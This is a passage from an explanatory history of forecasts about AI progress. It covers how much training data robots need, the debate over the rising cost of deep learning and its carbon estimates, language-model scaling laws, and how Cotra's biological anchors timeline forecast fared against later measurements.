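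Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, reviewed the ways of getting more training data for robots. People can steer robots by remote control while a computer records the joint movements, but this is slow. Simulation works for robots that walk or fly but is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny deformations at the point of contact are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. Goldberg recommends putting robots to work now on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and learning from the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages.

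Goldberg's 100,000 years is the amount of data that language models happened to get, so it isn't a lower bound on what a robot needs. Physical skill might take less or much more. He also expects data and learning to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and asks only when that will happen.

The supply of training data for robots has already grown quickly. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of robot. *EgoScale* (2026) describes one trained on about 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers that record a person's movements without a robot. The largest figure comes from the company Generalist AI, which said in 2025 that it had over 270,000 hours.

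| Collection | Hours | Years of nonstop recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg in August 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| *EgoScale* | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI | over 270,000 | 31 |

With 31 years of data already collected, closing a 100,000-year gap requires about 3,200 times as much. That would take under 12 years if the supply doubled annually, and three and a half if it grew tenfold a year. But not all of these collections are the kind Goldberg wanted, since film of a person's hands contains no motor commands.

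### What more robot data buys

In several studies, robots improved steadily as their training data grew. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the success rate on real robots was still rising at the end. In *EgoScale*, robots completed more of each task as the human video used for training increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The model's prediction error fell by about the same amount with every doubling, so each equal reduction took twice as many additional hours as the one before.

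A measured formula like this, relating a model's error to its size, data or training compute, is called a scaling law. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally followed such laws. The survey's most consistent finding is that variety of data matters more than volume, so a robot learns more from a hundred kitchens than from a hundred hours in one. It also cites work in which a model with broad earlier training needed three to five times less data to learn a new task.

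Some studies of robot learning measure only how far a predicted movement is from the one a person made in recorded data. This error may not predict how well a robot performs in the world, where a small early mistake can ruin everything that follows. In *EgoScale* it did predict the robots' performance, but *Physical AI* concludes that nobody has yet established a dependable link in general.

### The sense of touch

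Brooks thinks the data is the wrong kind. In his 2025 essay he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match people at manual work within decades. Two of the leading companies, Figure and Tesla, were training their robots on video of people at work. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons sense force as well.

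In an experiment by Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and failed to pick up a match dropped on the table. She still lit a match, but took about four times as long. The experiment shows that touch makes people fast and dependable, but that someone with good eyes and some feeling in the rest of her hand can manage without feeling in her fingertips.

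Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language by starting from data that people had already learned to record and transmit for human use. Speech recognition systems, for example, learn from sound that engineers have first split into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it and play it back. He expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

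This resembles the older argument that designers must build knowledge into a network, and the answer is similar. Given enough photographs, networks managed with much less built-in knowledge of images. A well-designed front end therefore looks like a way to save data, which still matters in a field that is short of it. Brooks also has a financial interest in the argument, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with makers of humanoids for investors' money.

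In September 2025 his colleague Benjie Holson, who thought that home robots were 15 years away, proposed a set of household challenges for robots, such as hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat his tests within months. One of the companies involved, Physical Intelligence, used robots with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no sense of touch. It has also published film of a robot packing customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, with people stepping in for the rest.

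These results count against a strong reading of Brooks, that any delicate work requires touch. They count less against his main point, because Physical Intelligence gave its model extra training for the challenge tasks, and Brooks had already complained that the skill shown in impressive films of one task doesn't carry over to the next. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes coping with new settings from moving accurately. A robot that has seen many kitchens may cope with a new one and still be clumsy, because the accuracy of its movements depends on how much it has practised them.

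So the claim may still hold for general physical skill, such as a ten-year-old's ability to load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. It is hard to tell how close robots are to this because, according to *IronMind* (2026), studies often report success on only a few real tasks, or only error on recorded data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that the known scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, rather than how it keeps acquiring skills on the job.

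If physical skill takes something like a lifetime of experience, many robots can gather that experience together, because what one learns can be copied to all the others. A hundred thousand robots working around the clock would record Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in one year. But, as Goldberg points out, nobody can collect data from general-purpose robots that don't exist yet, and companies will buy that many only if the robots are already useful.

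## The claim that deep learning would become too expensive, 2018–2022

By 2018, programs for images, speech and translation were improving quickly. Their developers had plenty of examples and used deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Critics could no longer say that such networks didn't work, so they argued that each further improvement needed so much more data, computing power and electricity that progress would soon stall.

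### Data hunger

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of the method and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". The first was that it is data-hungry. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can immediately say who has one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn from such a definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. The networks' learning was also often shallow. When two researchers added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 programs fell from 75 to 36 percent.

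Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing, there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning. Since data are never infinite, he concluded that developers would have to supplement deep learning with other methods for AI to solve unfamiliar problems with human-like flexibility. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares his list to Dreyfus's 1960s survey.

Within three years, networks could learn a new word from its definition, which Marcus had said they had no mechanism to do. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers told their language model GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence with the word in it. Marcus was still right that training required a lot of data, because GPT-3 had learned from 300 billion tokens. But its developers had to supply those tokens only once, not again for each new word or task.

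Others worried more about money. Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, said in 2019 that companies like his were already reaching the most computing they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, *Facebook VP*, 2019). Later that year he said that the top experiments cost seven figures and the cost was rising tenfold a year, but that it would never reach nine or ten figures because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that" (Fudzilla, 2019).

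### A curve fitted to 1,058 papers

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) forecast that deep learning would become too expensive. Its theoretical argument assumed that the number of parameters a network needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Training uses every parameter on every example, so doubling the examples quadruples the computing. Statistical error typically falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times the examples and 16 times the computing. Computing therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

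They then looked at what had happened in practice. From 1,058 papers on five tasks, they collected each system's error and estimated its computing in one of two ways. Some papers gave the number of operations in a single pass through the network. More of them described the hardware, so Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. If error falls as a power of computing, the points lie on a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. For ImageNet, the photograph-recognition test, the line based on single passes had a slope of −0.11, which gives

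computing needed ∝ (1 / error)⁹

Halving the error then takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing. The second measure gave an exponent of about 14 for ImageNet and 7.7 for answering questions about a passage. For three other tasks it was around 50, so halving the error would take about 10¹⁵ times as much computing.

Thompson and colleagues extended the lines to lower error rates and calculated what the computing would cost and how much carbon dioxide it would emit at 2020 prices and efficiencies. These are their power-law estimates for the first targets.

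| Test | Error in 2020 | Target | Computing (billions of FLOP) | Cost (dollars) | Carbon dioxide (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 11.5% | 5% | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| MS COCO (finding objects in pictures) | 46.7% | 30% | 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage) | 4.6% | 2% | 10¹⁵ | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| CoNLL 2003 (names in text) | 6.5% | 2% | 10⁴³ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁵ |
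| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

Reaching the ImageNet target would cost $100 billion, and an error rate of 1 percent would cost $10²⁰, about a million times the world's yearly output. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends", and that researchers would have to make it far more efficient or switch to other methods.

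The projections depended heavily on the choice of curve. Cutting the error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent is a factor of 2.3, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000, which gives the $100 billion projection. With the other ImageNet exponent, 2.3⁹ is about 1,800, and the projected cost falls to around $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the same data roughly as well and put the cost at $10¹⁹. The blogger blumx116 (2020), reviewing the paper soon after it appeared, thought the data might be too sparse to be useful and noticed that the trend in one graph came almost entirely from three outliers.

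### The carbon estimate and its correction

One of Thompson and colleagues' examples of extreme spending was the Evolved Transformer, a translation network that Google found by having a program try thousands of designs. They wrote that this search used more than two million hours of processor time and cost millions of dollars. Those figures match an estimate in Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which had become famous for its carbon emissions figure.

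Strubell and colleagues measured the power that processors drew while training several language models, then multiplied it by the developers' published training times. They added 58 percent for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity to emissions at the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. They estimated that training one large translation network emitted 192 pounds, while an automated search for a better network design emitted 626,155 pounds, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

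Two years later, Google researchers, including the people who had run the search, found that the figure was 88 times too high (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*). Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the program trained every candidate design at full size, but it had used a small stand-in task. The full-size network needed 2.3 times as much computing per step and processed eight times as much text at each step, which together made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The rest of the error, a factor of nearly five, arose because Google's chips and data centre were more efficient than the average ones in the estimate. The true total was 3.2 tonnes, about the emissions from three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

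Newspapers had added to the error by reporting the search's emissions as those of training a single model. A design search happens once, and many developers can then use the result. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the design to train one chatbot saved Google about 15 times the emissions of the search. They don't blame Strubell and colleagues, because the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered through the original paper on the search.

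The correction removed the sceptics' most famous number, but the growth it was meant to illustrate was real. Training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) expected total emissions from training to fall if the whole field adopted the best practices. But in 2024 Meta put the emissions from training its Llama 3.1 models at 11,390 tonnes, about 20 times GPT-3's, before counting its purchases of renewable energy.

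### Scaling laws

Developers were measuring the same kind of curve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers of different sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the researchers averaged this over a large body of text. With the best division of computing between model size and training time, they found

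loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula held across eight orders of magnitude of computing. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Every cut of 11 percent therefore costs another factor of ten, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, about a million, times the computing.

This curve is steeper than the one Thompson and colleagues fitted to ImageNet. It came from OpenAI, where Kaplan's co-workers trained GPT-3 a few months later despite the expense. They had the same sort of mathematics as the sceptics but drew the opposite conclusion, because they could also use the smooth curve to predict roughly how much better a larger model would be.

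The curve, however, described the training recipe of the time, which was wasteful. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing to make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, so most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that trained over 400 models, found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computing.

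Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the size of the adjustments made to a model during training, which developers usually shrink as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

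DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

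One of the formulas in that paper was itself slightly wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to data recovered from one of the paper's graphs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two are the loss added by the model's limited size and by the limited amount of training text. For Chinchilla these are 0.081 and 0.075, and adding all three terms gives a loss of about 1.97.

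If DeepMind had ten times the computing power, it could increase both N and D by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, because training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The penalty for limited model size would fall to 0.055 and the penalty for limited data to 0.049, bringing the loss to about 1.92. That would remove a third of the avoidable loss, but less than 3 percent of the total loss.

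By the same formula, a well-balanced model would have matched Gopher's loss with a little over 40 percent of Gopher's computing. This saving is useful but can be made only once, and after that each further gain still multiplies the computing required by a constant factor.

### The targets after 2020

In 2022 Google researchers trained CoCa, a network that learned from billions of labelled or captioned images and reached an ImageNet error of 9.0 percent. Extrapolating the curve with exponent 14 gives a cost of roughly $30 million for that error rate, about 30 times the 2020 figure. CoCa's main training run took five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, which would have cost outside customers about $800,000 at list prices. Thompson and colleagues had themselves estimated that three years of better methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing, but suspected that such gains helped less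 at the cutting edge.

The curve for object detection was much less accurate. In 2023 Co-DETR reduced the error on MS COCO to 34 percent, which would cost about three trillion dollars according to the fitted curve. Its network had about 300 million parameters, fewer than the 480 million in the network that Thompson and colleagues named as the state of the art on ImageNet.

Neither result met its target of 5 percent or 30 percent, so the forecast that nobody would reach those targets soon was right. But some of the targets were hardly worth reaching. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that about 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's test pictures were wrong, so a program could score below 5 percent error only by reproducing some of the mistakes. On SQuAD, people's error was about 9 percent by the same measure, twice that of the best program in 2020. The translation score counts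 how many words and phrases a program's translation shares with a reference translation. Good translators seldom choose the same words, so an excellent human translator would also miss the 30 percent target.

### What the money bought

In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, less than three years after Pesenti said nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment.

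OpenAI was paying for a model that could do many tasks, whereas Thompson and colleagues had studied systems that mostly did one job each. They estimated what each target would cost but not what reaching it would be worth. Paying ten times as much for a fifth fewer mistakes is usually a bad bargain for a company that wants a slightly better photograph sorter, but a language model's cost is spread over everything it can do. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on about 150 tasks, from high-school chemistry to common-sense puzzles, without training a separate model for any of them.

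Small reductions in loss also came with large gains in what a model could do. Chinchilla's loss on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles was only about 4 percent lower than Gopher's, but it made nearly a fifth fewer mistakes on MMLU. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that 15 months early.

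Training costs can also be spread across users. Strubell and colleagues found that developing one program for analysing grammar took 4,789 training jobs and 27 years of processor time, and few people outside research would ever use it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release. With that many users, a training cost of $100 million would come to $1 per user.

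The sceptics were therefore wrong about how much people would be willing to pay. Their curve was real, and it is why training costs rose so fast, but they compared those costs with the budgets of 2020, when nobody was selling a general-purpose model to the public. Some of the money came from investors rather than customers. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, many times what GPT-4 had cost to train, but by press accounts it still lost around $5 billion because it also had to run its models, develop new ones and pay its staff.

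*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Companies that expect many users train small models on far more tokens than this, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

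Strubell and colleagues also warned that universities would be priced out of this kind of research, and asked governments to build shared computing centres. That warning has held up better than their carbon figure. According to Stanford University's *AI Index*, companies produced 32 of the significant machine learning models of 2022 and universities three.

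## A forecast from biology and its error, 2020–2026

Thompson and colleagues had calculated what deep learning would cost at 2020 prices. That same summer Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, finished a forecast that assumed falling prices, growing budgets and better methods. It gave a 78 percent chance that somebody could afford to train world-changing AI by 2100. But its median date was about 2050, and for a few years it was among the most careful arguments that such AI was still decades away.

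Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much training compute such a model would need with 2020 methods and how fast better methods would reduce that amount. She also estimated how many FLOP a dollar would buy in each year and how much somebody would spend on one training run. The model becomes affordable in the first year that this spending buys the compute required.

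### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That figure covers only running a mind, so she used six methods to estimate the computation needed to produce one.

The lowest estimate treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because networks learn from far more data than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens that trained GPT-3. She also reasoned that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have built the model. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and gave less weight to anything below 10²⁷.

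Cotra's largest estimate treats evolution as the training run. She assumed that about 10²¹ nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any time and that each performs 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a combined 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She left out larger animals because they would hardly change the total. Even the seven billion people alive in 2020 come to only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and for most of history there were far fewer. She thought it about 90 percent likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. By her estimate, AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft well using less computation in its whole training run than evolution performed in one second.

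Cotra gave most weight to a calculation based on existing neural networks. She assumed that a transformative model would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP to process what a person takes in during one second. This is ten times the brain's figure, because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. At the usual ratio of computing to parameters, the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Extrapolating from measured scaling laws, it would need about 10¹³ training examples. If each example lasts H seconds, then

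training compute = 10¹⁶ × H × 10¹³ = H × 10²⁹ FLOP

Cotra's full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in every factor, gives a result about ten times higher. H is the horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A second or so may be enough for predicting the next word, but running a company might take years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, in three bands.

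The last calculation assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but must learn over horizons of years.

| Basis of the estimate | Typical FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Most that better methods could save by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 100-fold |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 100-fold |
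| Size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10,000-fold |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100,000-fold |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | – |

### What somebody could afford

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so training the model in the fourth row would have cost about $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's yearly output. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending on the largest run to double every two years after that, up to a limit of 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy. She based that limit on government spending on projects such as the Manhattan Project. She also expected better methods to halve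 the computing needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the row.

In a rough calculation for the fourth row, computing is about a thousand times cheaper by 2045, so a dollar buys 10²⁰ FLOP. If the American economy grows by 3 percent a year, 1 percent of its output is then about $440 billion, which buys about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. By then, better methods have also cut the requirement by a factor of a thousand, the most Cotra allowed, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Somebody can therefore afford this model in about 2045.

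Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* reports that combining all the rows gave about an 8 percent chance that somebody could afford a transformative model by 2030, rising to 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the early probabilities were too high, because some other obstacle might cause a delay, and the late ones too low, because researchers would have had decades to find a cheaper route.

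When Cotra posted the work on a forum as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". One reader there praised the framework for assuming almost nothing. For example, someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can raise the requirement and enter a rate at which data collection improves. This flexibility also means that the method can produce almost any date, depending on the numbers entered.

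### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known attack came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research who expected transformative AI sooner. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an invented conversation between himself and earlier forecasters. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second, his figure for the brain, by about 2010, and that human-level AI would come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with them. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had chosen a better biological quantity than Moravec but repeated his mistake.

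In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these can be plotted on a graph. He compared the method to reasoning that because the brain runs on 20 watts, human-level AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that people accept a comparison based on computation only because they know so little about how either uses it.

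He also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against history. If better methods halve the computing needed only every two or three years, then researchers using nothing invented after 2017 should have been able to match the language model GPT-2 with about twice its computing. Go programmers using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing. He found both claims absurd. He also pointed out that Cotra's date fit Platt's law, the joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away.

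Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the work, answered the point about watts. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes him as saying that he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more energy, and if machines began to see and recognise speech just as their energy use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought both conditions did hold when computing power was used in place of energy.

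Mark Xu, an AI researcher, answered the test against history by arguing that each method improves with more computing power within a certain range, beyond which the gains shrink. Old and new methods perform about equally well when computing power is scarce, and the new ones win mainly because they can use much more of it. Most of the improvement then comes from the extra computing power, although nobody could have used it without the new method.

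Yudkowsky acknowledged in the conversation that if biology gives no information about the date, it can't show that Cotra's date is too late. So he made two separate claims, that her method was worthless and that, on other grounds, her date was too distant. He now looks right that it was too distant, but he guessed wrongly about the reason. He suspected that scaling up GPT's design would stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3, and that something quite different would replace it. Instead, developers kept enlarging transformers and training them by gradient descent, and the models kept improving.

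### The parameter that mattered

An anonymous machine-learning blogger known as nostalgebraist made the narrower criticism that the long chapters about evolution and the genome hardly affected the date, because the model essentially assumed that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it. The blogger also noted that Cotra had admitted spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part, and had based that part mainly on one paper about image recognition.

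In 2022, Alexander tested the model by changing several assumptions at once. He gave the lifetime and evolution estimates more weight, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look robust. But some changes pulled the date forward and others pushed it back, so the test couldn't show how much each one mattered.

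In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with what had happened. Davidson's version allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Most of its inputs were close to Cotra's, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander applied Crox's scores to both. Cotra and Davidson had come close on the growth of spending and the fall in prices, but they had left out the lengthening of training runs, which raised the growth of actual computing to 3.6-fold a year. That was as much growth as they had expected from computing and better methods together.

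The forecast's largest error was on algorithmic progress. It predicted that better methods would make each FLOP about 30 percent more useful every year, but the measured gain was about 200 percent, or threefold. Combined with growth in raw compute, this made effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. If supply grows by a factor of g a year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. The first row below uses the growth in real computing, which is the expected 3.6-fold growth divided by 1.3. The "slow" and "fast" rows use the range of uncertainty in a later study of language models.

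| Assumption | Real computing, growth a year | Better methods, gain a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Years to cover 10¹² | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Only computing corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Only methods corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Both corrected, slow progress in methods | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 15 | 2035 |
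| Both corrected, fast progress in methods | 3.6 | 5.3 | 19 | 9 | 2029 |

This simple formula leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and on how much better methods can reduce the computing needed, so the first row gives 2042 instead of her own median date of 2052. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's fuller model, the model gave 2030. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone closes most of the gap.

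Cotra's limits on the gains from better methods made her error worse. In the fourth row of her table, she assumed that better methods could reduce the computing power needed by at most a thousandfold by 2100. At threefold a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years.

Nobody has yet trained a transformative model in Cotra's sense, so her date hasn't failed the way Moravec's did. Crox checked the rates in her calculation, and one was badly wrong. Her date depended on that rate more than on what she wrote about worms.

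### Measuring algorithmic progress

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained later image networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. On the fitted trend, the computing required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose roughly 70 percent a year.

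Cotra slowed that rate to a halving every two years or more. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not yet at training a transformative model, so progress toward the model should be slower. This sensible adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error. The rest came from the study itself, which used six networks, all for images. Its fixed target was the performance of a 2012 network, which later researchers had no particular reason to reach with less computation. Alexander writes that later work found the measured rate can vary by an order of magnitude, with much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones.

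Later estimates were faster. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, cites a December 2022 estimate from Epoch AI that the computing needed halved every nine months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. Retraining so many models would have been too expensive, so they fitted a scaling law in which each FLOP becomes steadily more useful over time. They estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The uncertainty ranged from five months to fourteen, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Even the slowest of these rates is a gain of 80 percent a year, far above 30 percent.

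The main dispute since then is over how to interpret that number. Multiplying 3.6 by 3.0 assumes that methods would have improved even if computing power had not grown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by retraining small models with the main innovations of the period removed. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain from better methods of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, the innovations together accounted for less than tenfold, and a survey of other published improvements added less than another tenfold.

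The experimenters found most of the missing gain when they compared two kinds of network at different sizes. Transformers and the older language networks they replaced differ little when training compute is scarce, but the transformer's advantage grows with compute, much the same pattern that Xu had described in defence of Cotra. With that effect included, the experiments and published estimates accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

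In chess, too, the relative importance of hardware and software depends on which year's performance one holds fixed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, reported a comparison between the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship and a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks much more important. But if the target is the level of play of 2015, software looks more important, because the old programs can't reach that level with any practical amount of computing.

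The 10.7-fold rate is therefore reasonable for Cotra's forecast only while real computing keeps growing fast. If that growth slowed sharply, measured progress in methods would probably slow too, and the dates in the last column of the table would be too early. A developer with the same small budget since 2012 would have gained at most about a hundredfold from better methods, or around 50 percent a year, which is not very far from what Cotra expected.

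### A defence and a rejoinder

Alexander partly defended Cotra. She had expected AI to keep improving smoothly as developers used more computing, at a time when many people doubted it, and correcting one or two numbers makes her model match current expectations. He thinks her odd estimates did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. Using only the estimate for a neural network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date. But he faulted her for giving the key rates single values instead of ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had made the same complaint in 2022 and had also guessed that methods would improve faster than she had assumed.

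Critics rejected even this partial defence. They argued that multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is roughly right. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But the method fails when one guess has nothing to do with the answer, and the critics held that the computing done by worms has no bearing on how engineers will build AI. One critic imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth by balancing a small chance that the world's economy ends with the return of Christ against a small chance that aliens arrive and make everyone rich. That figure looks sensible, but an economist who reaches it this way should not be trusted.

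The critics also disputed Alexander's claim that no great change of method had occurred. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, so a model's ability depends on the computing used while it runs as well as during training. By one estimate, GPT-5 took a little over twice the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the last. The critics saw this as exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky had warned about. Others replied that the gain was largely a one-off, since running a model for long enough on a problem eventually costs more than a person.

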